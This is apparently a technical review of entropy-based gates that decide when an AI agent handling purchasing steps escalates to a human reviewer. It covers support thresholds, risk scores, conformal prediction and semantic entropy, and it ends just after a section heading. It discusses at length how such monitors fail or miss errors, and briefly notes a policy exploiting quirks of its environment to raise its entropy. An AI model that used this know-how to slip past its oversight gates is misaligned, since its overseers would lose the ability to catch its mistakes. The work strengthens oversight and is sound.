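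The paper's abstract is misleading about these numbers. It says that refining 42 states into 668 raises state-action blind mass "from 0.0165 at τ = 50 to 0.1253 at τ = 1000". Both figures are for the 668-state version, so the increase comes entirely from raising the minimum. With the minimum fixed at 1,000 examples, refinement raises blind mass from 0.0324 to 0.1253, roughly a factor of four, and at 200 examples it raises it from 0.0077 to 0.0462, a factor of six.

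Splitting a state can't lower blind mass on the same data, because no part can have more examples than the whole. For the same reason, blind mass is never smaller for pairs than for states. We can therefore learn about purchasing only from the size of the increase.

### States that never occurred

Both sums use the log's own frequencies as the probabilities of future steps. A state that never occurred then has probability zero, and at a minimum of one example the blind mass is zero by construction, however much the log has missed. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, a companion paper, define the measure with true probabilities instead and use Good-Turing's $f_1/n$ for that case. We can extend the leave-one-out argument to any minimum. If we remove one step from the log, its state has fewer than $\tau$ examples left whenever it had at most $\tau$ to begin with. The Good-Turing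 version therefore counts states with at most $\tau$ examples, and the plain version counts states with fewer than $\tau$. At a minimum of 1,000 the two are nearly identical. At a minimum of one, the difference is the entire estimate. (The companion paper's abstract describes its results as Good-Turing estimates, but its methods section computes them from plain frequencies.)

The paper's main result is that about 95% of the probability falls in states with fewer than five examples, both in motion data from wrist sensors and in records of 275 hospital admissions. It presents this agreement as evidence of a general property of deployed systems, but the match more likely results from choices such as how finely to divide the sensor readings, since finer divisions raise the figure. On another sensor dataset in the same paper, blind mass rises as the number of states goes from 14 to 44 and then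 78.

In process mining, *SpeciAL4PM* (Kabierski, Imenkamp et al., 2024) treats an event log as a sample of what a process can do and applies methods that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey missed. A species can be an activity or a pair of consecutive activities. *Determining Window Sizes using Species Estimation for Accurate Process Mining over Streams* (Imenkamp, Kabierski et al., 2025) uses the sequence A, B, A, C, B, D, A, C, E as an example. Two of its nine events are activities that occur only once, so the simple Good-Turing estimate gives a 22% chance that the next activity will be new. Six of its eight consecutive pairs occur only once, so the estimated chance of a new pair is 75%. The sequence covers activities fairly well but transitions very poorly, much as the procurement log covers states better than choices.

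Imenkamp and colleagues warn that a small sample may contain no items that appear only once, which makes the estimated coverage 100%. They also work with processes that change over time, so many examples in a long log may no longer apply. A count such as $N(s)$ gives an old example the same weight as a recent one.

A state could also reach a minimum of 50 examples from a single long case. In the procurement log, 15.7% of all transitions repeat the previous activity, and 85% of service entries are followed by another service entry. Counting different cases instead of examples for each state would be a stricter test, and the log contains the data needed to do it.

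### An agent that always takes the favourite

State-action blind mass counts the actions that staff and systems took, including rare ones. The simulated agent always takes the most common action, so it would hardly ever enter a rare state-action pair, and the figure of one step in eight overstates the problem for this agent.

With a minimum of 1,000 examples, an agent of this kind has too few examples of the favourite action at between 4.6% and 12.5% of steps. The lower bound is the share of steps in states with fewer than 1,000 examples in total, because the favourite in such a state must also have fewer than 1,000. The upper bound is the state-action blind mass. If the favourite has fewer than 1,000 examples, so does every other action in that state, so the blind mass already includes all of the state's steps. With a minimum of 200 examples, the range is 1.1% to 4.6%.

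These ranges assume that the agent would reach each state as often as staff did. A live agent that never cancelled a goods receipt would rarely reach the states that follow a cancellation, and its mistakes might lead to states that staff seldom produced. The log does not show how large either effect would be.

A rare state-action pair is also less of a problem for entropy than the word "blind" suggests. If staff took an action 600 times in a state with 10,000 examples, its probability is 6%, give or take about a quarter of a percentage point. That estimate is precise, even though the pair falls below a minimum of 1,000. Similarly, the most common next action after the approval change has a probability of at most 61%, or about 840 of 1,379 examples, so every pair in that state falls below the minimum and all its steps count as blind. This happens because the choices are spread out, however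 reliable the distribution is. At a high minimum, state-action blind mass therefore partly measures the same spread that entropy does.

The 12.5% still measures how much of the past work consisted of choices with few precedents. When someone took a rare action even though the favourite had good support, an agent that always takes the favourite would have differed from the record. Some of those rare actions were probably mistakes or habits, and others, such as a cancellation after a wrong delivery, were presumably necessary. The figure is also directly relevant to agents that don't always take the favourite. A language-model agent may propose a rare action, and the company then has little record of what usually follows.

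### What extra context gains and costs

The coarsest state description has the most support, because it groups the most past cases under each state. Extra context is still useful because, on average, it can lower the entropy of the next step but never raise it. For example, Pal and Bhattacharya find that the steps around service entries become comparatively predictable once the state includes context.

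Adding detail to a state can lower the entropy, but it leaves fewer past cases in each state. Suppose staff cleared 30 of 60 past invoices in one state and blocked the other 30, so the entropy is 1 bit. A gate with a threshold of 0.5 bits and a minimum of 50 examples sends the step to a human because the choice is ambiguous. Suppose the state is then split by whether the price on the invoice matches the order, and staff had cleared all 30 invoices that matched and blocked all 30 that didn't. Each new state has an entropy of 0 bits but only 30 examples, so the gate still sends both to a human, this time for lack of support.

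Splitting the state still helps, because each new state needs only 20 more cases, whereas the company could have collected thousands more invoices without resolving the ambiguity in the original state. Until it has those cases, a designer who wants to use all 60 examples has to go back to the coarse, ambiguous state.

Adding a useless detail to the state will also appear to help. If we divide the same 60 invoices at random into 30 pairs and treat each pair as a state, staff will have done the same thing twice in about half of the pairs, so the average estimated entropy drops from 1 bit to about 0.5. If the state includes the invoice number, every invoice becomes its own state with an entropy of 0 bits, but the next invoice is no easier to predict. Testing the finer states on later cases exposes this, because a useless detail won't improve the predictions.

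In the procurement log, the bias is small on average. The Miller-Madow correction, summed over all 668 states and weighted by their frequency, is (3,262 − 668) / (2 × 1.34 million × 0.693), or about 0.001 bits per step. The approximation is poor for the rarest states, but states with fewer than 50 examples account for at most 1.65% of steps. With this much data, if average entropy fell when the number of states rose from 42 to 668, almost none of the fall would come from the bias. The bias is still a problem for individual rare states, because a gate has to decide one state at a time.

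### Matching the remedy to the kind of uncertainty

Support and estimated entropy together suggest what to do about a state:

| | Low estimated entropy | High estimated entropy |
|---|---|---|
| **High support** | Practice is regular. The agent is a candidate for acting alone. | Practice really does vary. Look for missing context, write a rule, or leave the decision to a person. |
| **Low support** | The clarity may be an accident. Escalate, and collect cases or merge similar states. | Escalate. More cases will show whether the spread is real. |

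When there are few past cases, entropy estimates are too low on average, so a high estimate is more trustworthy than a low one. A high estimate can still be wrong by chance. For example, if an action has a 99% probability but the log contains only two cases, one with that action and one without, the estimate is 1 bit, while the true entropy is 0.08 bits.

The rows and columns of the table roughly match statisticians' distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is ambiguity or randomness in the task itself, which remains however many examples we collect. *Epistemic* uncertainty is a lack of knowledge that more data can reduce. Lin and colleagues note that the two kinds call for different responses from an agent. The agent should ask the user what they meant when a request has several valid readings, but if it is missing a fact, it should look it up or defer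 to someone who knows.

The match is only rough because whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric depends on the state description. The action on the 60 invoices looked as random as a coin toss until the state included the price check. After that, the remaining uncertainty was epistemic.

There is an exact formula for separating the two. Let $\theta$ stand for the parameters of a model that predicts an outcome $y$ from a situation $x$. Instead of settling on one set of parameters, we keep every set that is plausible given the data, weighted by its plausibility. Then

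$$H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y \mid x,\theta)]\big) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p(y \mid x,\theta))\big] + I(y;\theta \mid x).$$

The left side is the entropy of the averaged prediction. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual models, which is the aleatoric part. The last term, the mutual information between the outcome and the parameters, is the epistemic part and measures how much the models disagree.

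Two equally plausible models predict whether staff will pay or block an invoice. If both assign 50% to each action, the averaged prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If one assigns 100% to payment and the other assigns 100% to blocking, the average is still 50/50 and the entropy is still 1 bit, but all of it is epistemic. An entropy gate that uses the averaged prediction can't distinguish these cases.

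An event log makes it fairly easy to keep a range of plausible probabilities. Suppose a state allows two actions and we start by treating every possible split between them as equally plausible. After one example, the averaged prediction is 2/3 to 1/3, with an entropy of 0.92 bits, of which 0.20 are epistemic. The plug-in estimate is 0 bits. After 60 examples split evenly, the total is 1 bit and the epistemic part is about 0.01. A minimum number of examples serves as a proxy for low epistemic uncertainty, and it may be easier to defend to an auditor because the result for one example depends heavily on the starting assumption.

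A deployed language model doesn't allow this separation because it is a single checkpoint, one fixed set of parameters saved from training. With only one model, there is no disagreement to measure, so the epistemic term is always zero and the formula attributes all the entropy to the task, even where the model lacks knowledge. Running the model a hundred times doesn't change that, because every sample comes from the same parameters. Lin and colleagues list several substitutes, such as training slightly different versions of the model and comparing their predictions. They also cite evidence that small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity can distinguish questions nobody could answer from questions a larger model could, so the internal activity contains some information about missing knowledge that the output entropy leaves out.

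## The escalation rule and how its threshold is set

Pal and Bhattacharya combine the entropy test with two others. In their gate, a step goes to a human if the state has too few past examples, or if its entropy is too high, or if too much money is at stake:

$$N(s) < \tau \quad\text{or}\quad H(s) > h_0 \quad\text{or}\quad w(s) > w_0.$$

In the main results, the minimum support $\tau$ is 50 examples and the limit $w_0$ on the risk score is 0.6, while the entropy threshold $h_0$ varies from 1 to 3 bits. All three tests depend only on the state, not on the action the agent proposes. A company can work out the verdict for all 668 states before the agent starts, and two orders in the same state always get the same verdict.

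### The risk score

To score a state, the paper takes the average absolute value $\bar V(s)$ recorded at its past examples and puts it on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 1:

$$w(s) = \frac{\log(1+\bar V(s))}{\max_u \log(1+\bar V(u))}.$$

Suppose the most expensive state has an average value of €1 million. A state that averages €150 scores 0.36 and one that averages €9,000 scores 0.66, so a sixtyfold increase in value less than doubles the score. The limit of 0.6 corresponds to about €4,000. If the most expensive state averaged €10 million instead, the same limit would correspond to about €16,000, so a single rare and very expensive state can change which ordinary orders a human reviews.

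The bigger weakness is that the score uses monetary value to measure consequences. Deleting a €20 order line for a seal scores 0.22, even if a production line stops because nobody can get another seal in time. Changing a storage location on a €50,000 item scores 0.78, although a clerk could change it back in a minute. Pal and Bhattacharya acknowledge this. They chose a score that anyone can compute from the public log, and recommend that a real deployment also count compliance and the later consequences of errors.

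The paper has a second score that does depend on the action, but uses it only to weight blind mass. Money contributes up to 0.6 of that score, and any of 18 "exception-sensitive" activities, such as deleting an order item or removing a payment block, adds the other 0.4. If this score replaced $w(s)$ in the gate, it would need its own limit, because an ordinary action could never exceed the current limit of 0.6, however expensive the item.

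### One order, step by step

In this example, a plant orders spare seals for €150, as a standard item without goods-receipt-based verification. The thresholds are 50 examples, 2 bits and 0.6, and the most expensive state again averages €1 million. Only the support and entropy for the delivery-indicator change come from the real log; the other numbers are invented.

| Latest event | Past examples | Entropy (bits) | Average value | Risk score | Verdict |
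|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order item created | 40,000 | 1.70 | €150 | 0.36 | Agent acts |
| Delivery indicator changed | 573 | 3.01 | €150 | 0.36 | Escalate (entropy) |
| Invoice cancelled | 12 | 0.00 | €150 | 0.36 | Escalate (support) |
| Quantity increased | 2,400 | 0.90 | €9,000 | 0.66 | Escalate (risk) |
| Goods received | 15,000 | 0.80 | €9,000 | 0.66 | Escalate (risk) |

After the order item is created, the agent takes the most common next step. Someone then changes the delivery indicator. The log has many examples of this change, but staff followed it with so many different actions that the entropy test stops the agent. Later, a clerk cancels a faulty invoice. All 12 precedents led to the same next step, so the estimated entropy is zero, and only the support test stops the agent.

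The buyer then orders far more seals, which raises the item's value to €9,000. The next action is clear and well supported, but the risk test fires. It fires again when the goods arrive and will probably fire at every remaining step, because the item's value stays the same. For expensive orders, this test is close to a rule that a human must approve every step.

### Why the tests are joined by "or"

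No row in the table fails more than one test, so if the gate required two or all three tests to fail before escalating, the agent would act alone throughout this order. Requiring low support and high entropy together would be especially bad, because entropy estimates from few examples tend to be too low.

Averaging the tests also lets serious problems through. *Modeling Clinical Concern Trajectories in Language Model Agents* (2026) scores a patient's condition as 0.4 times instability plus 0.4 times urgency plus 0.2 times loss of control margin, and escalates at 0.6. Even maximum urgency adds only 0.4, so urgency alone never triggers an escalation. This is intentional, because hospital wards usually escalate on combinations of abnormal signs. That seems reasonable when the signals are symptoms of one underlying condition. But the gate's three tests cover separate problems. A mistake can be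 expensive even when the next step is clear, and a low price doesn't make up for having 12 precedents instead of 50.

The drawback of joining tests by "or" is that each added test can increase the number of escalations but never reduce it. Three tests that each stop 10% of steps will together stop between 10% and 30%. The rule also lets through states that narrowly pass every test. A state with 51 examples, 1.9 bits of entropy and a risk score of 0.59 passes, although averaging the three measures might well have caught it.

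*Agentic SABRE* (2026), a system for detecting ransomware, also sends a case to an analyst if either the risk or the uncertainty is high. But when the risk is very high and the uncertainty is low, it contains the threat without waiting. The procurement gate has no such exception, which makes sense because most invoices can wait an hour, while ransomware can do damage during the analyst's review.

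### Choosing the entropy threshold

The simplest threshold is a fixed number of bits, which a manager can write into a policy and an auditor can check, but it may not work for another model or task. *Entropy Centroids as Intrinsic Rewards for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) finds that the average entropy of language-model output differs so much between problems that a fixed cut-off could flag nothing in some runs. It uses a percentile of each run's own entropies instead. This suits the paper's purpose of describing how entropy varies within a run, but it would be a poor rule for deciding when to ask a human. If the rule escalated the highest-entropy tenth of steps in every run, it would interrupt runs in which every step was clear, and it would let the agent continue without help on nine steps in ten even when it was uncertain throughout.

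The threshold can also be set as a share of the maximum entropy, as it is for the small policy trained by Bonetta and colleagues. But with the same share, the agent may act without asking on much worse odds in states with more options. At half the maximum, the most likely action has a probability of at least 50% when there are four possible actions, but it may have only 15% when there are 42.

A designer can also set the threshold according to how much help is available. *LEASH* (2026), in which a weaker computer-use agent hands difficult tasks to a stronger one, sets its thresholds at quantiles of the uncertainty scores on a set of reference tasks, so that a chosen share of tasks escalates. This uses only the ranking of the scores, so they don't have to correspond to real error rates. But a reliable agent and an unreliable one would escalate the same share of tasks. Connecting the threshold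 to mistakes requires labels, and *ExpSeek* estimates its thresholds from steps already marked correct or incorrect.

Finally, a threshold can come from costs. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) compares the cost of escalating now with the cost of letting a junior agent finish alone. Let $q$ be the senior agent's chance of success, $\gamma$ the cost of escalating and $L$ the loss from a failure. At the last step, the junior should escalate if its own chance of success is below

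$$q - \frac{\gamma}{L}.$$

With a senior who succeeds 95% of the time, a €5 escalation and a €100 loss, the cut-off is a 90% probability of success. It is higher earlier in the task, because escalating also saves the cost of the junior's remaining steps. Of these methods, only this one gives a reason for where the threshold should be, but the threshold is a probability of success, which entropy determines only loosely. Converting 90% into a number of bits would require measuring how often the agent is right at each level of entropy.

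### Why a budget drifts once help arrives

In *ReDAct*, Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) set a budget of $K$ requests for help per task. Their agent uses a small language model and passes uncertain steps to a larger one. To find the threshold, they run the small model alone on calibration tasks, try each resulting uncertainty score as the threshold, and keep the one that would have brought the average number of requests per task closest to $K$. A higher threshold never produces more requests, so the search is easy.

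Calibration runs without help can overestimate how often the agent will ask for it, because getting help changes the later steps. Suppose every calibration run contains one ambiguous step, with an entropy of 2.5 bits. In half the runs, the small model chooses wrongly and then goes through four more steps above 2 bits. That makes an average of 1 + (0.5 × 4) = 3 steps above 2 bits per run, so a limit of three requests per run gives a threshold of 2 bits. In use, the large model gets the ambiguous step right, and the four extra steps never occur. The agent then makes only one request per run, so the designer could have set a lower threshold.

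The rate of help can also drift above the budget. If the small model usually gets stuck early when it works alone, with help it will reach later steps that the calibration runs rarely reached, and it may need more help there. Piatrashyn and colleagues report only a slight discrepancy in their experiments. They suggest removing it with a warm-up period in which help is switched on and the threshold is adjusted until the average rate matches the budget. A budget computed from the procurement log would have a similar problem, since a live agent would reach a different mix of states from the one in the log.

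In *Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat*, Farzaneh and Simeone (2026) avoid the drift by calibrating with help switched on from the start. Their agent runs on a small local model and can pass a step to a larger model in the cloud. They run whole tasks under each setting in a grid, recording task performance and the share of steps the cloud model took. They keep only the settings that pass a statistical test on both measures, with a correction for the number of settings tried. If future tasks resemble the calibration tasks, the chosen setting meets both the minimum performance and the limit on help with a probability of at least 90%.

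This is a much better guarantee than a budget that held only on average, but it would be expensive with human helpers. The coding experiment used 45 settings and about 154 calibration problems. With multi-step tasks and a person on call, the same design could take nearly 7,000 supervised runs.

The settings also include how long the model reasons before it acts. Farzaneh and Simeone found that extra reasoning can make the local model overconfident in a poor action, so it no longer asks for help. Changing a model's reasoning budget may therefore invalidate its threshold.

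If no threshold passes the tests, the paper's agent continues without help. The paper calls this conservative because it can't exceed the limit on cloud calls. A gate meant to protect a company from its agent's mistakes should do the opposite and send every step to a human for review when no threshold passes.

### Conformal prediction

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a method that builds a set of plausible actions instead of measuring how spread out the distribution is. The robot asks for help whenever the set contains more than one action.

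A language model first proposes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model assigns a probability to each option. To decide which options are plausible, the researchers collect 400 example situations and label the right option in each. This took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones. For every example, they calculate one minus the probability that the model gave to the right option. For a success rate of 85%, they take roughly the 85th percentile of these scores. If that percentile is 0.8, every option with a probability of at least 20% counts as plausible.

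This rule makes the robot ask when two actions are tied at 50%, because both go into the set. It lets the robot act when one action has 70% and thirty others have 1% each, because only the most likely action goes in. A 2-bit entropy gate would do the opposite in both cases.

The method guarantees that, in new situations drawn from the same source as the examples, the set will contain the right action at least 85% of the time. This holds even if the model's own probabilities are inaccurate. If the model tends to give right answers low probabilities, the cut-off calculated from the examples is lower, so the sets are larger and the robot asks more often. When Ren and colleagues switched from Google's PaLM 2 to GPT-3.5, which had a bias towards options D and E, the share of correct plans stayed above the 85% target, but the rate of requests for help rose from 67% to 86%.

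For tasks with several steps, the method scores each example by the step at which the model gave the right action its lowest probability, so that the guarantee covers the whole sequence. The example sequences assume that every earlier step was correct, which matches what the robot will encounter as long as its sets contain the right actions and the human chooses well. This deals with the drift problem, but scoring by the worst step sets a strict standard in long tasks, so the robot asks for help often. In a food-sorting experiment with a real robot arm and a target of 75%, the robot completed 74% of trials, compared with 38% without help. It asked for help at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials.

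The 85% is an average over situations, so the rate can be much lower in a rare kind of situation if it is higher in common ones. The guarantee also assumes that the human never errs and that the robot can carry out the plan. In a kitchen test, 87% of plans were correct but only 76% of tasks succeeded. On the procurement log, the "right" action would be whatever staff did next, so the method could guarantee only that the set usually contained the recorded action.

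More recent work tries to reduce the number of requests. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, train the model itself to produce smaller sets, by penalising strong rivals to the right action whenever the right action is already in the set. In a simulated grid world with six actions and a target of 95%, the help rate fell from 12.7% of steps with ordinary training to 9.7%. The same trained model shows how steeply the price of certainty rises:

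| Target | Steps with a request for help | Missions completed without help |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 1.0% | 92.2% |
| 90% | 4.4% | 70.3% |
| 95% | 9.7% | 49.8% |
| 96% | 13.3% | 38.3% |

Wang and colleagues also tested the old threshold on a smaller grid with different objects, where the formal guarantee no longer applies. The planner still got 98.1% of missions right, with help at 6% of steps. This is encouraging, but the test had only 80 missions, and the smaller grid may have been easier.

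### Sharing control gradually

An entropy gate gives each step entirely to the agent or entirely to a human. Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, use entropy to divide control between them. An operator steers a robot arm with a game controller, and the program uses the arm's movement and the operator's gaze to infer which of six objects the operator wants. It divides the entropy of this guess by its maximum to get $\hat H$. It then chooses a movement, giving weight $\hat H$ to following the operator's commands and weight $1 - \hat H$ to moving towards the likely target.

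At the start all six objects are equally likely, so $\hat H$ is 1 and the operator has full control. Once one object reaches 90% probability and the others share the rest equally, $\hat H$ is 0.27 and the program's aim has most of the weight. This entropy measures the program's uncertainty about the operator's goal, not about its own next action.

In a study with 20 participants, operators took an average of 4.4 seconds to pick up an object with the new method, compared with 11.2 and 24.7 seconds with two existing methods. Only the new method uses gaze, and the researchers have not yet tested it without gaze, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from entropy. Participants reported no greater sense of control with the new method than with the better of the two existing ones.

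Blending human and robot control works for a robot arm because the arm can move partly in each direction, but an agent can't blend its decision to pay an invoice with a clerk's decision not to. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026) object in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* that blending also needs human input at every moment, so the operator is never free to do anything else. For office work, a closer equivalent would be to vary the form of oversight, so that the agent notifies a person at moderate entropy and stops completely only at high entropy.

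### After the agent stops

Besides setting a threshold for when the agent asks, someone has to decide what the reviewer sees. A conformal rule produces a list of options, which Ren and colleagues turn into a plain-language question. If none of the options is right, the human can supply another action or halt the robot. An entropy gate produces only a number. The reviewer needs to know at least which test fired, because a case with 12 precedents, one with a dozen competing next steps and one with a €9,000 order require different checks.

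The designer must also decide how much context to hand over and for how long. Farzaneh and Simeone transfer the full history, but the small model resumes after one step. *LEASH* gives the stronger agent the instruction, the current screenshot and the recent steps, and leaves it in control until the task ends. This uses more of the stronger agent's time but avoids repeated interruptions.

Sometimes the human doesn't respond to an escalation. In Banik and Hovakimyan's model for a flying drone, the autopilot keeps control if it asks for a handover and the human does nothing, which is sensible because something has to fly the drone. A purchasing agent can usually wait or try a second reviewer. If it takes its most probable action after a timeout instead, escalation only delays the mistakes it was supposed to prevent.

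Deciding whether reviewers' answers should update the next-action distribution is harder. The cancelled-invoice state had 12 examples, so it would reach the minimum of 50 after 38 reviews, and if the answers all agreed, the agent would start to act alone. The delivery-indicator state would change much more slowly because its 573 old examples are so varied. Even under a new, completely consistent policy, it could take about a thousand reviews to bring the entropy below 2 bits. The company might do better to discard the old examples and restart the count. Reviews would not affect the risk test, however many there were.

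The agent's own actions should not count as new examples. If they did, the most probable action would gain probability every time the agent took it, and the entropy would fall without anyone having checked whether that action was right. Reviewers who approve suggestions out of habit would have much the same effect. Answers collected only when the agent asks come mostly from hard situations, so they also aren't a fair sample for recalibrating a conformal rule.

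## Cases where entropy and the need for a human come apart

An entropy gate sends a step to a human because the next-action distribution is spread out. That is a good use of the human's time if:

- the spread means that the agent doesn't know which action is best;
- the candidate actions differ in value, so a wrong choice costs something;
- the human is more likely than the agent to choose well.

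If all of this holds, asking pays most where entropy is high.

Yang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Prompt Intervention*, give a formal version of the argument. They study language models that reason at length before answering, and their intervention involves no live reviewer. A program inserts a phrase that pushes the model towards a particular kind of step, such as moving on or summing up, because these models waste many steps on rechecking. The algebra applies to human decisions too. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the value the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then carries on as usual. The value of forcing an action $a_I$ is

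$$\text{VoI}(s,a_I) = Q(s,a_I) - \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,Q(s,a),$$

which is the value of the forced action minus the average value of what the agent would have done alone.

When entropy is near zero, the agent almost always takes one action, $a^*$, so the gain is $Q(s,a_I) - Q(s,a^*)$. Yang and colleagues argue that this is zero or negative, because an action the model picks with such confidence is probably the best one. When $k$ actions are equally likely and the forced action is the best of them, the gain is

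$$\frac{k-1}{k}\big(Q(s,a_I) - \bar Q_{\text{rest}}\big),$$

where $\bar Q_{\text{rest}}$ is the average value of the other candidates.

Suppose an agent gives equal probability to four ways of handling an invoice, of which one saves €100 and the others save nothing. Left alone, the agent saves €25 on average, so a reviewer who forces the right action gains the company €75. With two candidates the gain would be €50, and with eight about €88. The number of candidates affects the gain only through the factor $(k-1)/k$, which rises from one half for two actions towards 1. The rest of the gain depends on how much better the forced action is than the others are on average. If all four actions save €100, the entropy is still 2 bits but the gain is zero. If the reviewer forces one of the worthless actions in the original example, the company loses €25. The derivation assumes, but doesn't establish,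 that confident actions are right and that whoever intervenes knows the best action.

### When a wide spread is harmless

Suppose an agent has to correct five fields on an order, and the sequence doesn't matter. If it is equally likely to start with any of them, the distribution over its first action has an entropy of 2.32 bits, so a gate with a 2-bit threshold stops the agent to ask a human. The human can't improve the result, because every sequence ends with the same corrected order.

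Some of the entropy in an event log comes from events that clerks don't control. The 42 activities in the procurement log include "Vendor creates debit memo", a step taken by the supplier, which Pal and Bhattacharya list among the activities that deserve extra caution. A clerk also can't record an invoice before it arrives. Where the rules let the invoice arrive before the goods, the next event depends partly on which one the supplier sends first. Entropy may then be high even if the clerk's only sensible action was always to record whatever had come in. A reviewer can't predict which will arrive first any better than the agent can. An auditor could remove this part of the entropy by counting only the steps that an agent could take, but someone who knows the process would have to mark them.

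Differences in staff habits can also raise entropy. If five clerks handle equal numbers of similar exceptions and each always responds with a different action, the combined entropy is 2.32 bits, although no clerk hesitated. The log records which clerk took each action, so an auditor can compute the entropy for each clerk separately, which in this example would be zero. But the auditor still can't be sure that the clerks differed only by habit, since managers may have given them different kinds of cases.

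The spread may also come from a fact missing from the log. Suppose half the suppliers with late deliveries had phoned to say that the goods were on their way. Clerks who took such a call waited, and the others cancelled the order. The logged choices split evenly, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each clerk had a good reason. The agent should escalate in this case, provided the reviewer can find out whether the supplier called. Escalating would waste time if the split came from interchangeable habits, but the entropy could be the same. An agent that reads the company's email might already have this information, in which case the log's entropy overstates the agent's uncertainty.

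### Wordings, meanings and actions

A language model can also spread its probability over several wordings of one action. To account for this, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure *semantic entropy*, the entropy of sampled answers after grouping them by meaning. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* explains that the grouping relies on natural-language inference, which tests whether one sentence implies another. If ten samples word "clear the invoice" in ten different ways, the entropy of the wordings is 3.32 bits but the semantic entropy is zero. If half the samples say to clear the invoice and half say to block it, the semantic entropy is 1 bit.

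According to the same clinical review, semantic entropy detected wrong answers better than token-level confidence did, both in question answering and in longer texts. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* offers one explanation, which is that models tend to answer even when a question exceeds their knowledge, and incompatible answers to the same question suggest that the model has no stable belief about it. This is good evidence that varied answers indicate ignorance, at least for factual questions. Those usually have one right answer, while an agent choosing an action may have several right options.

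Semantic entropy is used as a general alarm, but Farquhar and colleagues designed it specifically for confabulations, which are wrong answers that vary arbitrarily from sample to sample. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has a semantic entropy of zero.

Lin and colleagues identify a further problem with applying the method to actions. Two sentences are equivalent if they mean the same thing, but whether two actions are equivalent also depends on their consequences in the task. "Pay on Monday" and "pay on Friday" mean different things. The difference is unimportant if the invoice is due next month, but paying on Friday costs more if a discount expires on Wednesday. Changing the price on an order line gives the same final order as deleting the line and creating a new one, unless the supplier has already received the old line and ships both. Two payment instructions can differ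 by one digit in the account number and send the money to different people.

To group actions properly, a program therefore has to predict what each one would lead to in the current state. A program that could do this reliably would already have much of the information the reviewer was meant to provide. A designer can still write grouping rules for common cases, such as corrections that can be made in any order. Rules that separate equivalent actions cause false alarms, while overly broad rules hide real choices, for example by treating "hold the invoice" and "reject the invoice" as one action.

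### When only one action is safe

If the car in front brakes hard, a self-driving car has to slow down at once. On an empty road, it hardly matters whether the car speeds up a little or drifts slightly to one side. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, call the first kind of situation a critical state. They define critical states in two ways. By the first definition, a state is critical if the entropy of the policy's next-action distribution is *below* a threshold. The second uses values:

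$$\max_a Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_a Q(s,a) > t,$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. The left side is the value of intervention from Yang and colleagues' formula, for an agent that acts completely at random and a reviewer who picks the best action. So the two papers use nearly the same quantity, but Yang and colleagues expect it to be large where entropy is high, and Huang and colleagues where entropy is low.

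They disagree because they have different policies in mind. Huang and colleagues use maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards the policy for its results plus $\alpha$ times its entropy. The policy learns to act randomly where the choice makes little difference and decisively where it matters. (Training on results alone can produce a policy with almost no entropy anywhere, and then the entropy definition would make every state critical.)

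Suppose the last step of a task has two possible actions and $\alpha$ is worth €100. The best policy under this kind of training makes the better action $e^{\Delta/\alpha}$ times as likely as the worse one, where $\Delta$ is the difference in value.

| Difference in value | Probability of the better action | Entropy (bits) | Average gain from a perfect reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | 50% | 1.00 | €0 |
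| €127 | 78% | 0.76 | €28 |
| €220 | 90% | 0.47 | €22 |
| €460 | 99% | 0.08 | €5 |

The reviewer is most useful when the entropy is about 0.76 bits and useless at 1 bit, where the two actions are equally good. A gate with a high threshold would escalate only the cases where the reviewer is useless. This holds only if the policy has learned the correct values of the actions. If the agent gives each action a 50% probability because it knows nothing about them, the difference in their values could be any size.

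The last row is harmless for the same reason. If training had taught the policy the wrong action there, its entropy would be just as low, but it would make the €460 mistake 99% of the time, and a perfect reviewer would be worth €455. An entropy gate would still let the agent act without asking. Huang and colleagues do almost the reverse of an entropy gate by having a person review what the robot does in its critical states before anyone uses it. The person can decline to use the robot if it takes a wrong action in one of those states or if an obviously dangerous situation is missing from the set.

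The two methods are more alike once the robot is running. The person is supposed to take over in a state she considers critical if the policy's own critical states included nothing like it. The policy's entropy would be high in such a state, so an entropy gate would also stop the policy there. But the gate would stop it in unimportant high-entropy states too, where the person would let it continue.

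To test the idea, Huang and colleagues asked 60 people to judge two driving policies, one trained for 10,000 iterations and the other for 3,000. The policies crashed at similar rates, once per 700 and once per 640 time steps, but the less-trained one failed in some simple traffic situations. Participants saw either ten critical states from each policy, a set of random states, or a one-minute drive. Only those who saw the critical states were significantly more inclined to take control from the less-trained policy than from the other. They also rated the less-trained policy lower on trust, but that difference was not statistically significant.

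This is decent evidence for showing people the states where the choice matters most, but it doesn't test whether low entropy identifies those states. The researchers in the driving study selected critical states by the value of the actions, which they had found more reliable than entropy because a policy may exploit quirks of its environment to raise its entropy. An event log doesn't contain these values, so an auditor of the procurement process would have to estimate them to use the better definition.

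A program can check some critical purchasing steps without using entropy or a human reviewer. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) uses the rule that only approved vendors may receive purchase orders. An agent that puts 99% probability on choosing an unapproved vendor has very low entropy, but a program can compare the vendor with the approved list just before the order goes out. The paper reserves human judgment for questions without a clear test, such as whether the agent ranks suppliers fairly.

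### When the reviewer doesn't know either

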